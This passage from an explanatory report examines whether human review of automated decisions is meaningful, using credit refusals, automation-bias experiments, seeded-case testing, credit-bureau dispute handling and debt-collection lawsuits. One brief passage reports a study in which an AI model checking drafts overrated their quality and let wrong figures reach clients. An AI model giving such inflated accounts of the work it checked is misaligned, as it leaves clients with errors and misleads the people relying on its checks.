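The lender's calculation depends on the 12-minute figure. The easiest way to get such a figure is to time reviewers at work, but if they are already rushed, the result shows only how long a rushed review takes.

RubinBrown's *The Missouri Project* (2014), an accounting firm's study for the American Bar Association, shows how large the difference can be between the time spent on a case and the time it needs. The firm analysed 25 weeks of time records from Missouri's public defenders, leaving out court appearances and travel. The lawyers spent an average of 2.3 hours on a misdemeanour and 4.4 hours on a felony in the two less serious classes. A panel of experienced defence lawyers estimated that adequate work would take 11.7 and 25.0 hours respectively. RubinBrown states that the time records could not show whether the time was sufficient.

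The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. For the less serious felony cases, their average estimate for meeting the client in person fell from 309 minutes in the first round to 246 in the second. The panel then settled each figure at a final meeting. The public defenders' second-round average was 254 minutes, close to the private lawyers' 233, even though public defenders might be expected to exaggerate how much time they need. But both groups were judging their own profession's work, and nobody tested whether clients did better when lawyers spent that long.

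A lender can run a more direct test because many of its errors can be checked. It could start with several hundred past refusals and add seeded cases. Senior staff would decide the correct answers without time pressure, and the lender would time other reviewers working at their own pace to find a sensible range of time limits. It would then give reviewers files with random time limits from that range, and count how many wrongful refusals they catch and how many correct refusals they mistakenly reverse. The limits are random because reviewers normally spend longer on difficult files, which could make longer reviews look less accurate even if the extra time helped.

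Bartolucci and Vivo assume that reviewers catch fewer errors in each additional minute than in the one before, and that they miss some errors however long they spend. The table applies their equation to the lender with invented values. It assumes that reviewers can never catch 10% of the errors, and that each minute they catch about 22% of the catchable errors that remain.

| Minutes per review | Wrongful refusals caught | Reviewers needed for 20,000 refusals |
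| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 33% | 5 |
| 6 | 70% | 17 |
| 12 | 86% | 34 |
| 24 | 90% | 67 |

Accuracy improves very little after 12 minutes. Doubling the time to 24 minutes would require nearly twice the staff and catch another 4% of the errors. The gains don't stop at an exact point, so someone has to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable before 12 minutes can be considered enough. A real curve might also rise in steps, for example if reviewers catch almost no errors until they open the credit record and then find most of them at once.

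Naito suggests using everyday records. For each type of task, the organisation plots reviewers' error rates against their daily workload, then sets the workload safely below the point where errors begin to rise. It repeats the check with deliberately planted errors to detect any later decline in reviewers' accuracy. This costs less than an experiment, but the records must include some days when reviewers were not overloaded.

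The times should come from logs or direct observation, because people judge their own speed badly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, notes that in one experiment software developers' estimates of how much AI had sped them up were off by about 40 percentage points.

The lender will need new measurements when its reviewers' tools change. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool on people checking requests for default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued does not respond. With the tool, reviewers took about 26% less time and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The same time saving would shorten the lender's reviews from 12 minutes to just under nine, so it could check every refusal with 25 reviewers instead of 34. It should reduce the number of reviewers only if its own tests show that accuracy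 does not fall.

Managers often set throughput quotas by the opposite calculation, starting from the budget. A manager who can pay for five reviewers divides 20,000 monthly refusals among them and sets a quota of 4,000 files a month each. This allows 1.8 minutes per file, whether a file has two pages or 200, because the figure depends only on the budget and the number of refusals. If the reviewers meet the quota, their logged time will average 1.8 minutes or less per file, which the manager may mistake for evidence that a review takes no longer. A workload cap based on the measured 12 minutes would be 600 files a month for each reviewer.

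## How review becomes rubber-stamping and how to detect it

A reviewer who has 1.8 minutes for a file that needs 12 will approve many wrong outputs, but giving her more time does not always help. She may trust the software more than the evidence in the file. She may have seen so few errors that she has stopped looking for them, or learned that every disagreement brings extra work and questions from her manager. A lender will gain little from hiring more reviewers if they rubber-stamp mainly because they have to fill in a form justifying each override.

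### Less time and less searching

Some of the best evidence on review time comes from research on patent examiners. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) follows about 9,000 examiners at the US patent office through more than a million applications. The office allots each examiner hours per application, enforces the allotment with quotas, and cuts it by 10 to 15% at each promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner has 45.1 hours per application at the junior grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at the senior grade GS-14.

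Frakes and Wasserman could therefore compare the same examiner before and after promotions, instead of comparing lenient examiners with strict ones. An examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. Promoted examiners also supplied a smaller share of the earlier publications that patents cite, a rough sign that they searched less. They relied less on rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents.

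Some of the additional patents were probably mistakes. Many inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. US patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners.

After promotion, patent examiners grant more patents and use the most time-consuming kind of rejection less. Shortage of time explains this pattern, especially the drop in those rejections, better than reduced supervision does. Supervisors stop checking some decisions at the top grades, but grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that brought no formal change in supervision, and then tended to fall again the longer an examiner stayed at a grade. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks at the lower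 grades too.

The examiners erred towards granting because US law requires them to grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it. A loan reviewer is in a similar position if she can confirm a refusal with one click but must explain an override, so the software's answer stands when she runs out of time. The patent study can't show whether she would also defer to the software when she had time to disagree, because the examiners had no software recommending an answer.

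### Trusting the software over the file

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of this bias. Experiments suggest that the bias can be strong even among professionals.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

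Expertise also gave limited protection in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment in which people judged tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions did better on the same questions, which is good evidence that the advice misled the others.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The AI's advice reduced the mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

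The AI's advice also misled some specialists. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), a specialist who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the advice corrected a specialist who had been wrong alone. The countdown did not make the harmful switches more common, since 19 happened with it and 19 without. But the estimates that resulted from those switches were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it, and the specialists generally relied more on the AI when they were timed.

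Each of those averages is based on only 19 estimates. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the switches may have occurred only because people are inconsistent when they make a hard estimate twice.

Other experiments on time give mixed results. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people made a decision before seeing an AI's recommendation, and those who had more time were more likely to change their minds and accept it. Hurried people may stay with whichever answer came first, which is the software's answer when a reviewer's screen opens with its decision. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to follow wrong advice more often, though this was a trend and not a firm result.

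These findings don't necessarily contradict the patent study. A pathologist looking at a tissue image already has the evidence in front of her, while a patent examiner has to search for it. Extra time probably helps most when the reviewer has to open another document to find the error.

Reviewers also do better when they can check a recommendation quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. The tool in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* backed each recommendation with quotations from the court file. In that experiment, 66 law students decided questions such as whether creditors had sued too late. Students without the tool were right in 78% of cases, the tool alone was right in 87%, and students using it were right in 88%.

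The students using the tool caught most of its mistakes. They were one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven legal requirements, though these differences were not statistically significant. They also worked under good conditions, with 80 minutes of training, an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's own staff average four minutes.

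### When errors are rare

If one refusal in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each file will encounter an error every 40 hours of work on average. The EDPS's *TechDispatch* warns that reviewers become less vigilant when a system rarely fails. Naito points out that as systems become more accurate, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of the remaining errors.

*Counting the Bandages* illustrates the trade-off with an AI model as the reviewer. When the model overrated the quality of the drafts it was checking, it let a wrong figure reach the client in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. It saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but fixing the missed errors took an average of 135 minutes per draft. People may respond differently, but they face a similar temptation to check less, especially if someone else has to fix the errors.

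Reviewers may also lose the ability to judge a case themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills that oversight needs. A loan officer who once assessed applications from scratch but now only confirms refusals gets little practice at recognising a good borrower whose file looks unusual.

Most laboratory experiments reveal little about this problem because they include so many wrong suggestions. In the mammography study, after the first ten suggestions, 30% were wrong. A radiologist who encounters an error every few images has far more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who encounters one a week.

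### When only disagreement has a cost

Even a little extra work can discourage overrides. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right one. Those with the extra step made fewer corrections and missed more errors.

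They also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). The extra step seems to have deterred careless overrides as well as justified ones. A lender that requires written reasons only for overrides could therefore expect fewer wrongful reversals, but also more wrongful refusals that nobody corrects. It could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons for some confirmations, chosen at random after the reviewer has decided.

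Employees have more to lose than online workers, because their managers may question their overrides. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If a bank's managers clearly want fewer risky loans, its reviewers may confirm a doubtful refusal without anyone telling them to.

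Paying reviewers for accuracy might offset these pressures. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 participants in which having money at stake improved accuracy by making people more willing to override the AI's advice. But Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from offering the most accurate tenth of participants a 75 pence bonus, which may have been too small or too hard to win. An employer also needs to know the right answers before it can pay for accuracy, and it usually knows only how many files each reviewer has closed and how many decisions she has reversed.

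### A thousand refusals and 50 mistakes

Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 applications, and 50 of those refusals are wrong. Clara, who reviews the refusals, catches 60% of the errors, so she corrects 30 and leaves 20. She also wrongly reverses 1% of the 950 correct refusals, which adds about ten bad loans. Her review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions from 50 to about 30.

David wrongly reverses 1% of the correct refusals too, but he catches only 10% of the errors. He corrects five, leaves 45 and adds about ten, so the lender ends up with about 55 mistakes, compared with 50 without his review.

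Emil doesn't read the files. He has heard that management is worried about rubber-stamping, so he reverses 4% of the refusals at random. On average, his 40 reversals correct two of the software's errors and overturn 38 correct refusals. That leaves 86 wrong decisions, made up of 48 errors he missed and 38 he introduced.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct refusals reversed | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
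| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| Clara | 30 | 9.5 | 3.95% | 29.5 |
| David | 5 | 9.5 | 1.45% | 54.5 |
| Emil | 2 | 38 | 4% | 86 |

Clara and Emil have nearly the same override rate, although she removes about two-fifths of the wrong decisions and he adds almost three-quarters as many again. The formula for Ana and Ben assumed that reviewers never reverse a correct refusal. Without that assumption, if *f* is the share of correct refusals that the reviewer wrongly reverses, the formula becomes:

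override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the reviewer corrects more wrong decisions than she introduces. If 5% of the software's refusals are wrong and she wrongly reverses 1% of the correct ones, she has to catch more than 19% of the errors. If the software improves so that only 1% of its refusals are wrong, she has to catch more than 99% of them. Better software therefore makes it much harder for a reviewer to improve on its decisions, unless she also makes fewer wrongful reversals.

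This arithmetic gives equal weight to a wrongful refusal and a bad loan. Someone who considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad would keep David, because the five wrongful refusals he corrects would outweigh the 9.5 bad loans he adds. Emil's reversals would be worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal were more than 19 times as bad as a bad loan. A lender and its regulator may well disagree about that ratio, so they could draw opposite conclusions from the same results about whether review is working.

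An override rate does set a ceiling on the errors a reviewer can have caught. If a separate audit shows that 5% of refusals are wrong, David's 1.45% means he caught at most 29% of them, even if every one of his overrides was right. The rate also helps compare reviewers who receive files at random. If one reverses 1% and another 8%, they are applying different standards, and at least one of them is making mistakes. A sudden drop in the rate after managers introduce a quota is a good reason to look at the files, provided the software and the applicants have not changed.

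The rate can't show whether the overrides were right or how many errors the reviewer missed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). David does both, and his rate doesn't separate them. The EDPS reports an audit which found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases. The disagreements in the other 5% could come from officers like Clara or officers like Emil.

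A minimum override rate would be a poor remedy for rubber-stamping. Emil's method is the quickest way to meet it.

### Time logs and seeded cases

Time logs are a weak guide to the quality of reviews, except when reviews are impossibly quick. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on each figure whether they got it right or wrong, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, slower participants missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

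People can also spend time on a task without thinking about it. Participants interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described continuing to interact with an AI without necessarily reasoning about the content. A reviewer who knows her employer tracks review times can open a file and answer her email. Believable review times are harder to fake across many files. If she spends three minutes on both a two-page application and a 200-page one, she is probably working to a set time.

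Seeded cases measure a reviewer's accuracy, which an override rate does not. The lender mixes them into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewer which ones they are, and removes them before any decision takes effect. Files with a wrongful refusal show how many errors she catches, and files with a correct refusal show how often she reverses one by mistake. Emil would do badly on both measures. Airport security uses a version of this called threat image projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives the screener immediate feedback on whether she spotted them. The EDPS recommends seeding to keep reviewers alert, since reviewers then encounter errors more often.

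A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A test of that size is enough to distinguish Clara from David, but not to rank two competent reviewers. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

The choice of which errors to plant matters even more. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate how many natural ones a reviewer would catch. Beck and colleagues planted several kinds, and participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A manager who wants good results could therefore plant only wrong digits and report a catch rate of 82%. Someone outside the team should choose the errors, preferably from real cases that the lender later had to correct.

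Reviewers can game the test by learning to recognise the planted files. They may notice an invented address or a file they have seen before, and tell their colleagues. The ICO toolkit suggests another test, a "mystery shopping" exercise in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. Reviewers could adapt to that too if the misleading information always took the same form.

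### Second reviewers and appeals

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. The EDPS contrasts this with sequential review, where the second person confirms or challenges a decision she can already see. Sequential review is cheaper, but the second reviewer may defer to the first just as the first deferred to the software.

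To keep the second reviewer blind to the software's decisions, the lender has to remove the score and any notes from each file. It also has to mix in approved applications, because if she receives only refusals, she knows what the software decided before she opens them.

A blind second review also lets the lender estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose Clara found 30 errors in her 1,000 refusals, and a second reviewer finds 30 genuine errors in the same refusals, 18 of which Clara had also found. If Clara's overall catch rate is also 18 out of 30, or 60%, the 30 errors she found are 60% of the total, which must be about 50. The two reviewers found 42 different errors between them, so about 8 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to catch the easy ones and miss the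 hard ones, their findings will overlap more, and the lender will underestimate how many errors remain.

Reviewing everything twice doubles the work, so most organisations would have to recheck a random sample. A second reviewer who missed nothing would find about six wrongful refusals in a sample of 300 that Clara had confirmed, and about 14 in a sample of 300 that David had confirmed. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb for showing that errors are rare. The number of rechecks needed, all without an error, is three divided by the highest error rate you would accept. To show that fewer than 1% of confirmed refusals are wrong, the lender needs about 300 rechecks with no errors.

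A disagreement does not prove that the first reviewer was wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained research assistants spent an average of 14 minutes per case establishing the right answers, but pairs of them still disagreed 12% of the time about one requirement, on the date of the last payment. The researchers brought in a third assistant and took the majority view. Two reviewers on the same team can also undermine a recheck by agreeing to confirm anything doubtful, and a manager can undermine it by picking simple files. Random selection and second reviewers from another department make both harder.

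The lender can count reversals on appeal with little effort, and they come from real errors instead of planted ones. But the count depends on who appeals. Clara leaves 20 wrongful refusals in place and David leaves 45. If 5% of the people they wrongly refused appeal and win, the lender will see one reversal from Clara's files and about two from David's, a difference that could easily be chance. Appeals also don't reveal loans the lender should have refused, because people who get a loan do not appeal.

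A successful appeal may not mean the reviewer made a mistake. If an applicant sends in a new payslip, the original refusal may have been correct on the evidence the reviewer had. The lender should therefore record whether each reversal rested on new evidence or on something already in the file.

Organisations can keep reversals low without improving their reviews. They can make the appeal form hard to find, or grant a loan when the applicant appeals and record the case as withdrawn. They can also send appeals back to the team that made the original decisions, to be reviewed under the same quota. If that team spends three minutes on each file and confirms nearly every decision, the reversal rate will be close to zero and will look like proof that the first reviews were sound.

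## Credit: refusals, disputed records and debt claims

Much of what a lender knows about an applicant comes from a credit bureau, a separate company that collects people's payment histories from banks and other businesses and may turn each history into a score. That score may determine the result before a lender's employee opens the application.

### When the score is the decision

The leading European case on this is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit bureau. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated OQ's credit score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, kept the weights secret and said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action, so OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden referred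 the case to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about lenders' behaviour. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only evidence at another.

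The Court was also concerned about "a risk of circumventing" Article 22 if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports. The bank would then have had to give OQ an explanation it couldn't provide, because only SCHUFA knew the formula, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then returned to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether a German exemption allows solely automated credit scoring.

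The ruling gives lenders a practical reason to let employees depart from a bureau's score. If a lender refuses nearly every applicant with a low score, the bureau has made the decision, and that decision must fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22. Having an employee confirm each refusal doesn't help if the employee always follows the score. If employees weigh the score against payslips, bank statements and the applicant's explanation, and sometimes lend despite a low score, the lender has a good argument that it makes the decision itself.

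The Court set no percentage for "strongly", and how often lenders follow the score is an awkward test of it. Ana, a careful reviewer, read every file and confirmed 99% of refusals, so by that test she would seem to depend on the score as much as the banks in *SCHUFA* did.

A bureau's secrecy also makes the reviewer's work harder. She can't tell which entry lowered the score, so she has to compare the bureau's whole record with whatever the applicant sent. That takes time, and it works only if the bank asked for documents.

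### The EU right to human intervention in consumer credit

*SCHUFA* helps determine whether a decision was solely automated. Borrowers do not have to prove that to get a human review under the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but excludes mortgages. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then ask the lender for human intervention, which consists of a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing; a chance to express a point of view; and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

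The word "involves" covers far more decisions than "based solely" does in Article 22. A bank can avoid Article 22 if its employees take a real part in every refusal, but it must still review a refusal on request if software helped assess the applicant.

EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) gives member states until 20 November 2025 to adopt national rules, which apply from 20 November 2026. The right is therefore only weeks old, and a borrower has to rely on her own country's legislation for it.

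The directive could increase the number of reviews considerably, because lenders must tell refused applicants about the automated assessment and how to contest the result. If the share of the bank's 3,000 refused applicants who ask for a review rose from 2% to 10%, the bank would have 300 reviews a month instead of 60. At 20 minutes each, including the reply, they would take 100 hours, or most of one reviewer's productive month.

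All of these figures are invented, partly because real ones are hard to find. Lenders do not routinely publish how many refusals each employee reviews, how long a review takes or how often it changes the result, and Article 18(8) doesn't require them to. The documented figures on reviewer throughput in credit come mostly from American litigation, and they concern disputed records and unpaid debts rather than refused applications.

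### Reasons and investigations in US law

US federal law does not give refused credit applicants a general right to human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain that she can ask for them. Software can generate those reasons. Colorado's new law will cover lending, despite lenders' objections, but a borrower elsewhere generally has to accept the refusal or apply to another lender.

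She can, however, challenge the record behind it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) lets people dispute information held by a credit bureau. The bureau must then conduct a "reasonable reinvestigation" free of charge and correct or delete any entry it finds to be wrong or can't verify. The act does not expressly say that a person must carry out the investigation.

A dispute could involve little investigation, as George Saenz's did. He owed $512 for medical treatment, and in August 2003 a debt collector, NCO, accepted $333 in full settlement. When the debt stayed on his record, he disputed it with the bureau TransUnion, then disputed it again, enclosing NCO's settlement offer and the receipt for his money order. TransUnion did not send NCO the documents or ask whether it had received the $333. NCO's automated system replied both times that he still owed the money. TransUnion removed the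 debt in January 2007, after Saenz had sued.

### How a disputed record travels

The bureau first turns the complaint into a code. An agent reads a letter or takes a call, finds the disputed entry and picks a code such as "Claims account closed". Congress heard in the 2000s that bureaus used five of the 26 codes then available for 84% of disputes. People who complain online usually choose from a menu. The US consumer finance regulator's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (CFPB, 2025), filed against the bureau Experian, alleges that Experian's menu leaves out useful options. Someone in Saenz's position has to choose "Account paid in full", because there is no option for a settled debt. Experian then sends the lender a code meaning that she disputes the account's status, although a code for settlements exists.

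If a consumer attaches documents to a dispute, Experian's policy is for an agent to decide whether they are conclusive enough to correct the record immediately. The agent can side with the consumer at this stage, but the CFPB says Experian resolves only a minority of disputes this way.

Otherwise the bureau sends a one-page electronic form through e-OSCAR, a system the bureaus own jointly. The form contains the consumer's details, the disputed entry, the code and sometimes a short description. The bureau must send it within five business days and include all the relevant information it received. The bureaus did not forward consumers' documents until about 2013, according to *Automated Injustice Redux* (2019), a report by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group.

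The lender or debt collector checks the entry and replies with a two-digit code meaning that the record is right, or that the bureau should change or delete it. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), employees of a large card issuer testified that they confirmed names, addresses and account codes but never consulted the underlying documents. The company argued that the law required nothing more. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that an investigation requires "some degree of careful inquiry". Comparing the bureau's record with the lender's database can't reveal an error that came from that database.

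Finally, the bureau applies the lender's answer and writes to the consumer. It normally has 30 days from receiving the dispute to finish the investigation. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), an order that Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the exchange with lenders as "almost entirely automated". According to the order, Equifax accepted the lender's answer without review in the vast majority of disputes. The CFPB alleges that Experian accepted even impossible answers, such as an overdue balance larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment dated a month after the borrower had paid everything off.

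Several people may therefore handle a dispute without any of them deciding who is right. In 2006 a former TransUnion dispute processor testified that she chose a code and sent the dispute to the creditor, and that if the consumer and creditor disagreed, "it's up to the creditor to make the decision". An Equifax vice-president testified in 2007 that the company's contractors in the Philippines did not telephone or email consumers or lenders. Even with an hour for each dispute, these workers could not have reviewed it meaningfully, because they had no authority to reach a different result.

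State attorneys general tried to change this in 2015. Their settlements with the three large bureaus require an agent with discretion to make the requested change to review a consumer's documents if the bureau does not otherwise make it. This comes close to requiring human review of disputes that include documents. But in 2017, according to the National Consumer Law Center, the CFPB reported that one or more bureaus had failed to consider attached documents and had relied entirely on the lender. The 2025 order found that Equifax's agents had not reviewed most documents submitted online, which violated the company's own policy.

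### How many disputes an agent handles

*Cushman v. Trans Union*, a federal appeals case decided in 1997, provides a rare figure for an individual agent's workload. TransUnion paid its clerks $7.50 an hour and expected them to complete ten investigations an hour, or 80 in an eight-hour day. That allowed six minutes and 75 cents of labour for each dispute. The court said a jury could find 75 cents too little to spend, given the harm an error can do to a borrower.

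The quota is about 30 years old, and the more recent figures cover whole companies. Experian typically processes over a million disputes a month, according to the CFPB, and Equifax about 765,000. If agents spent six minutes on each dispute and had 120 productive hours a month, Experian would need at least 833 of them to handle a million disputes. At 12 minutes per dispute, it would need 1,667. It would need far fewer if most disputes went from a web menu to a lender's computer and back without an agent's involvement, so individual agents' workloads can't be reliably estimated from the totals.

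Missed deadlines suggest that people or systems could not keep up. The CFPB alleges that Experian forwarded more than 2 million disputes late between January 2018 and October 2021. At a million disputes a month, that would be about 4%. The CFPB found that Equifax had also missed many deadlines, and named "staffing issues" among the causes.

A credit bureau that runs out of time to investigate a disputed entry can delete it, since the law does not let the bureau keep information it hasn't verified. Experian allegedly deleted more than 100,000 entries in a year instead of investigating them within 30 days, and later put some of them back. Deleting an entry helps the consumer even if she was wrong about the debt, but restoring it can undo a correction she thought she had won.

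Equifax paid a $15 million penalty. The order requires it to write rules for spotting illogical answers, identify lenders that investigate badly, and look at earlier disputes before deciding against someone who has complained repeatedly. The dispute-handling requirements do not set a number of agents or a minimum time.

Experian called the CFPB's suit an "attempt to legislate through enforcement" and argued that the CFPB had sued too late, according to Law360. The court dismissed some claims in May 2025 and again in August, each time letting the CFPB amend its complaint, then refused to dismiss the third version in October. The latest ruling listed in the CFPB's case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, dates from 26 January 2026 and concerns Experian's defences. The two sides were still gathering evidence after that ruling, and no court had decided whether the allegations were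 true. The CFPB has dropped six other credit-reporting cases, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), so the Experian suit is unusually important. In a comment to California's financial regulator, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) still called the dispute system "an automated travesty".

### Mortgage affidavits signed in bulk

The FCRA leaves some doubt about whether a person must be involved. In many US states, a mortgage company that wants to repossess a home through the courts must file an affidavit stating what the borrower owes. This clearly requires a person, because whoever signs the affidavit swears that they know its contents to be true.

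In 2009 and 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document-signing team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. He checked the borrower's name and some of the figures but did not read the rest or inspect the attached records. The press called the practice "robo-signing". His account of what he skipped was stronger evidence against the practice than the monthly total that made headlines. A good team could in theory have prepared 10,000 accurate documents for him to sign, but he could not truthfully swear to personal knowledge of records he had never opened.

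GMAC said that the problem was procedural and that the facts about the loans were accurate. That may have been right in most cases, since many of the borrowers had stopped paying. But the affidavits took the place of witness testimony, and a court that relied on them could not tell which ones were accurate. A judge in Maine found that GMAC had submitted Stephan's affidavit in bad faith and ordered it to pay the homeowner's legal costs.

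Other large companies had done the same. In 2012 the five biggest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent, reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It required signers to have personal knowledge of what they swore to. It also banned volume-based pay that encouraged "undue haste", which addressed one reason employees sign without reading.

### Four seconds for a lawsuit

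Daniel Bock owed about $8,000 on a credit card. A company called Midland bought the debt and hired the law firm Pressler and Pressler, which sued him in New Jersey in 2011. Software and staff who had no law degrees had prepared the claim. They checked for missing information, bankruptcy, a bad address or an expired deadline, and then filled in a standard form.

The form went to the one lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey claims. He had the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another, and typed "GD", for "good", to add his signature. Computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. The lawyer reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected ten. On an average day he reviewed 300 to 400, and on some days as many as 1,000.

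Bock settled the debt for $3,000 and sued the firm under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which bans misleading statements by debt collectors. He argued that a lawyer's signature implies a lawyer's review. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, the federal judge, McNulty (2014), agreed and held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it, and has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it.

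McNulty relied mainly on the time, reasoning that no inquiry could have taken place in four seconds and that the lawyer had not worked on the case before. He also relied on the fact that nobody at the firm had looked at Bock's card agreement or the contract by which Midland said it had bought the debt, although the complaint's first claim was that Midland owned it. He added that the four seconds might have mattered less if the lawyer had learned the contents of those documents some other way.

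The number of complaints played a smaller part. In an earlier New York case, *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz*, the judge found it compelling that two lawyers had handled at least 211 collection letters in a day, but she also relied on their failure to obtain the client's file. Pressler cited a Maryland case in which a lawyer's name appeared on about 11,668 other collection suits, but the judge had dismissed the claim because it contained too little detail about how the firm reviewed its cases. A high total may only mean that a firm put one name on many people's work, whereas a log for a single file shows the longest time the lawyer could have spent on it.

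The firm said that consumer debt cases are simple, that forms and computers were enough to handle them, and that its standardised process was its "secret sauce" in a competitive business. It also argued that nothing in the complaint was false. McNulty replied that the complaint falsely implied that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. He saw nothing wrong with automation itself, and he did not find that Bock had owed less than Midland claimed. Earlier checks by other staff could not replace the lawyer's own, and most concerned basic details.

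The firm appealed. Two federal regulators, the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission, filed a brief supporting Bock, arguing that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) reports. In 2016 the appeal court sent the case back over whether Bock had suffered the kind of harm that entitled him to sue, and did not decide how much review is enough. The district court then ruled for him again, according to insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*.

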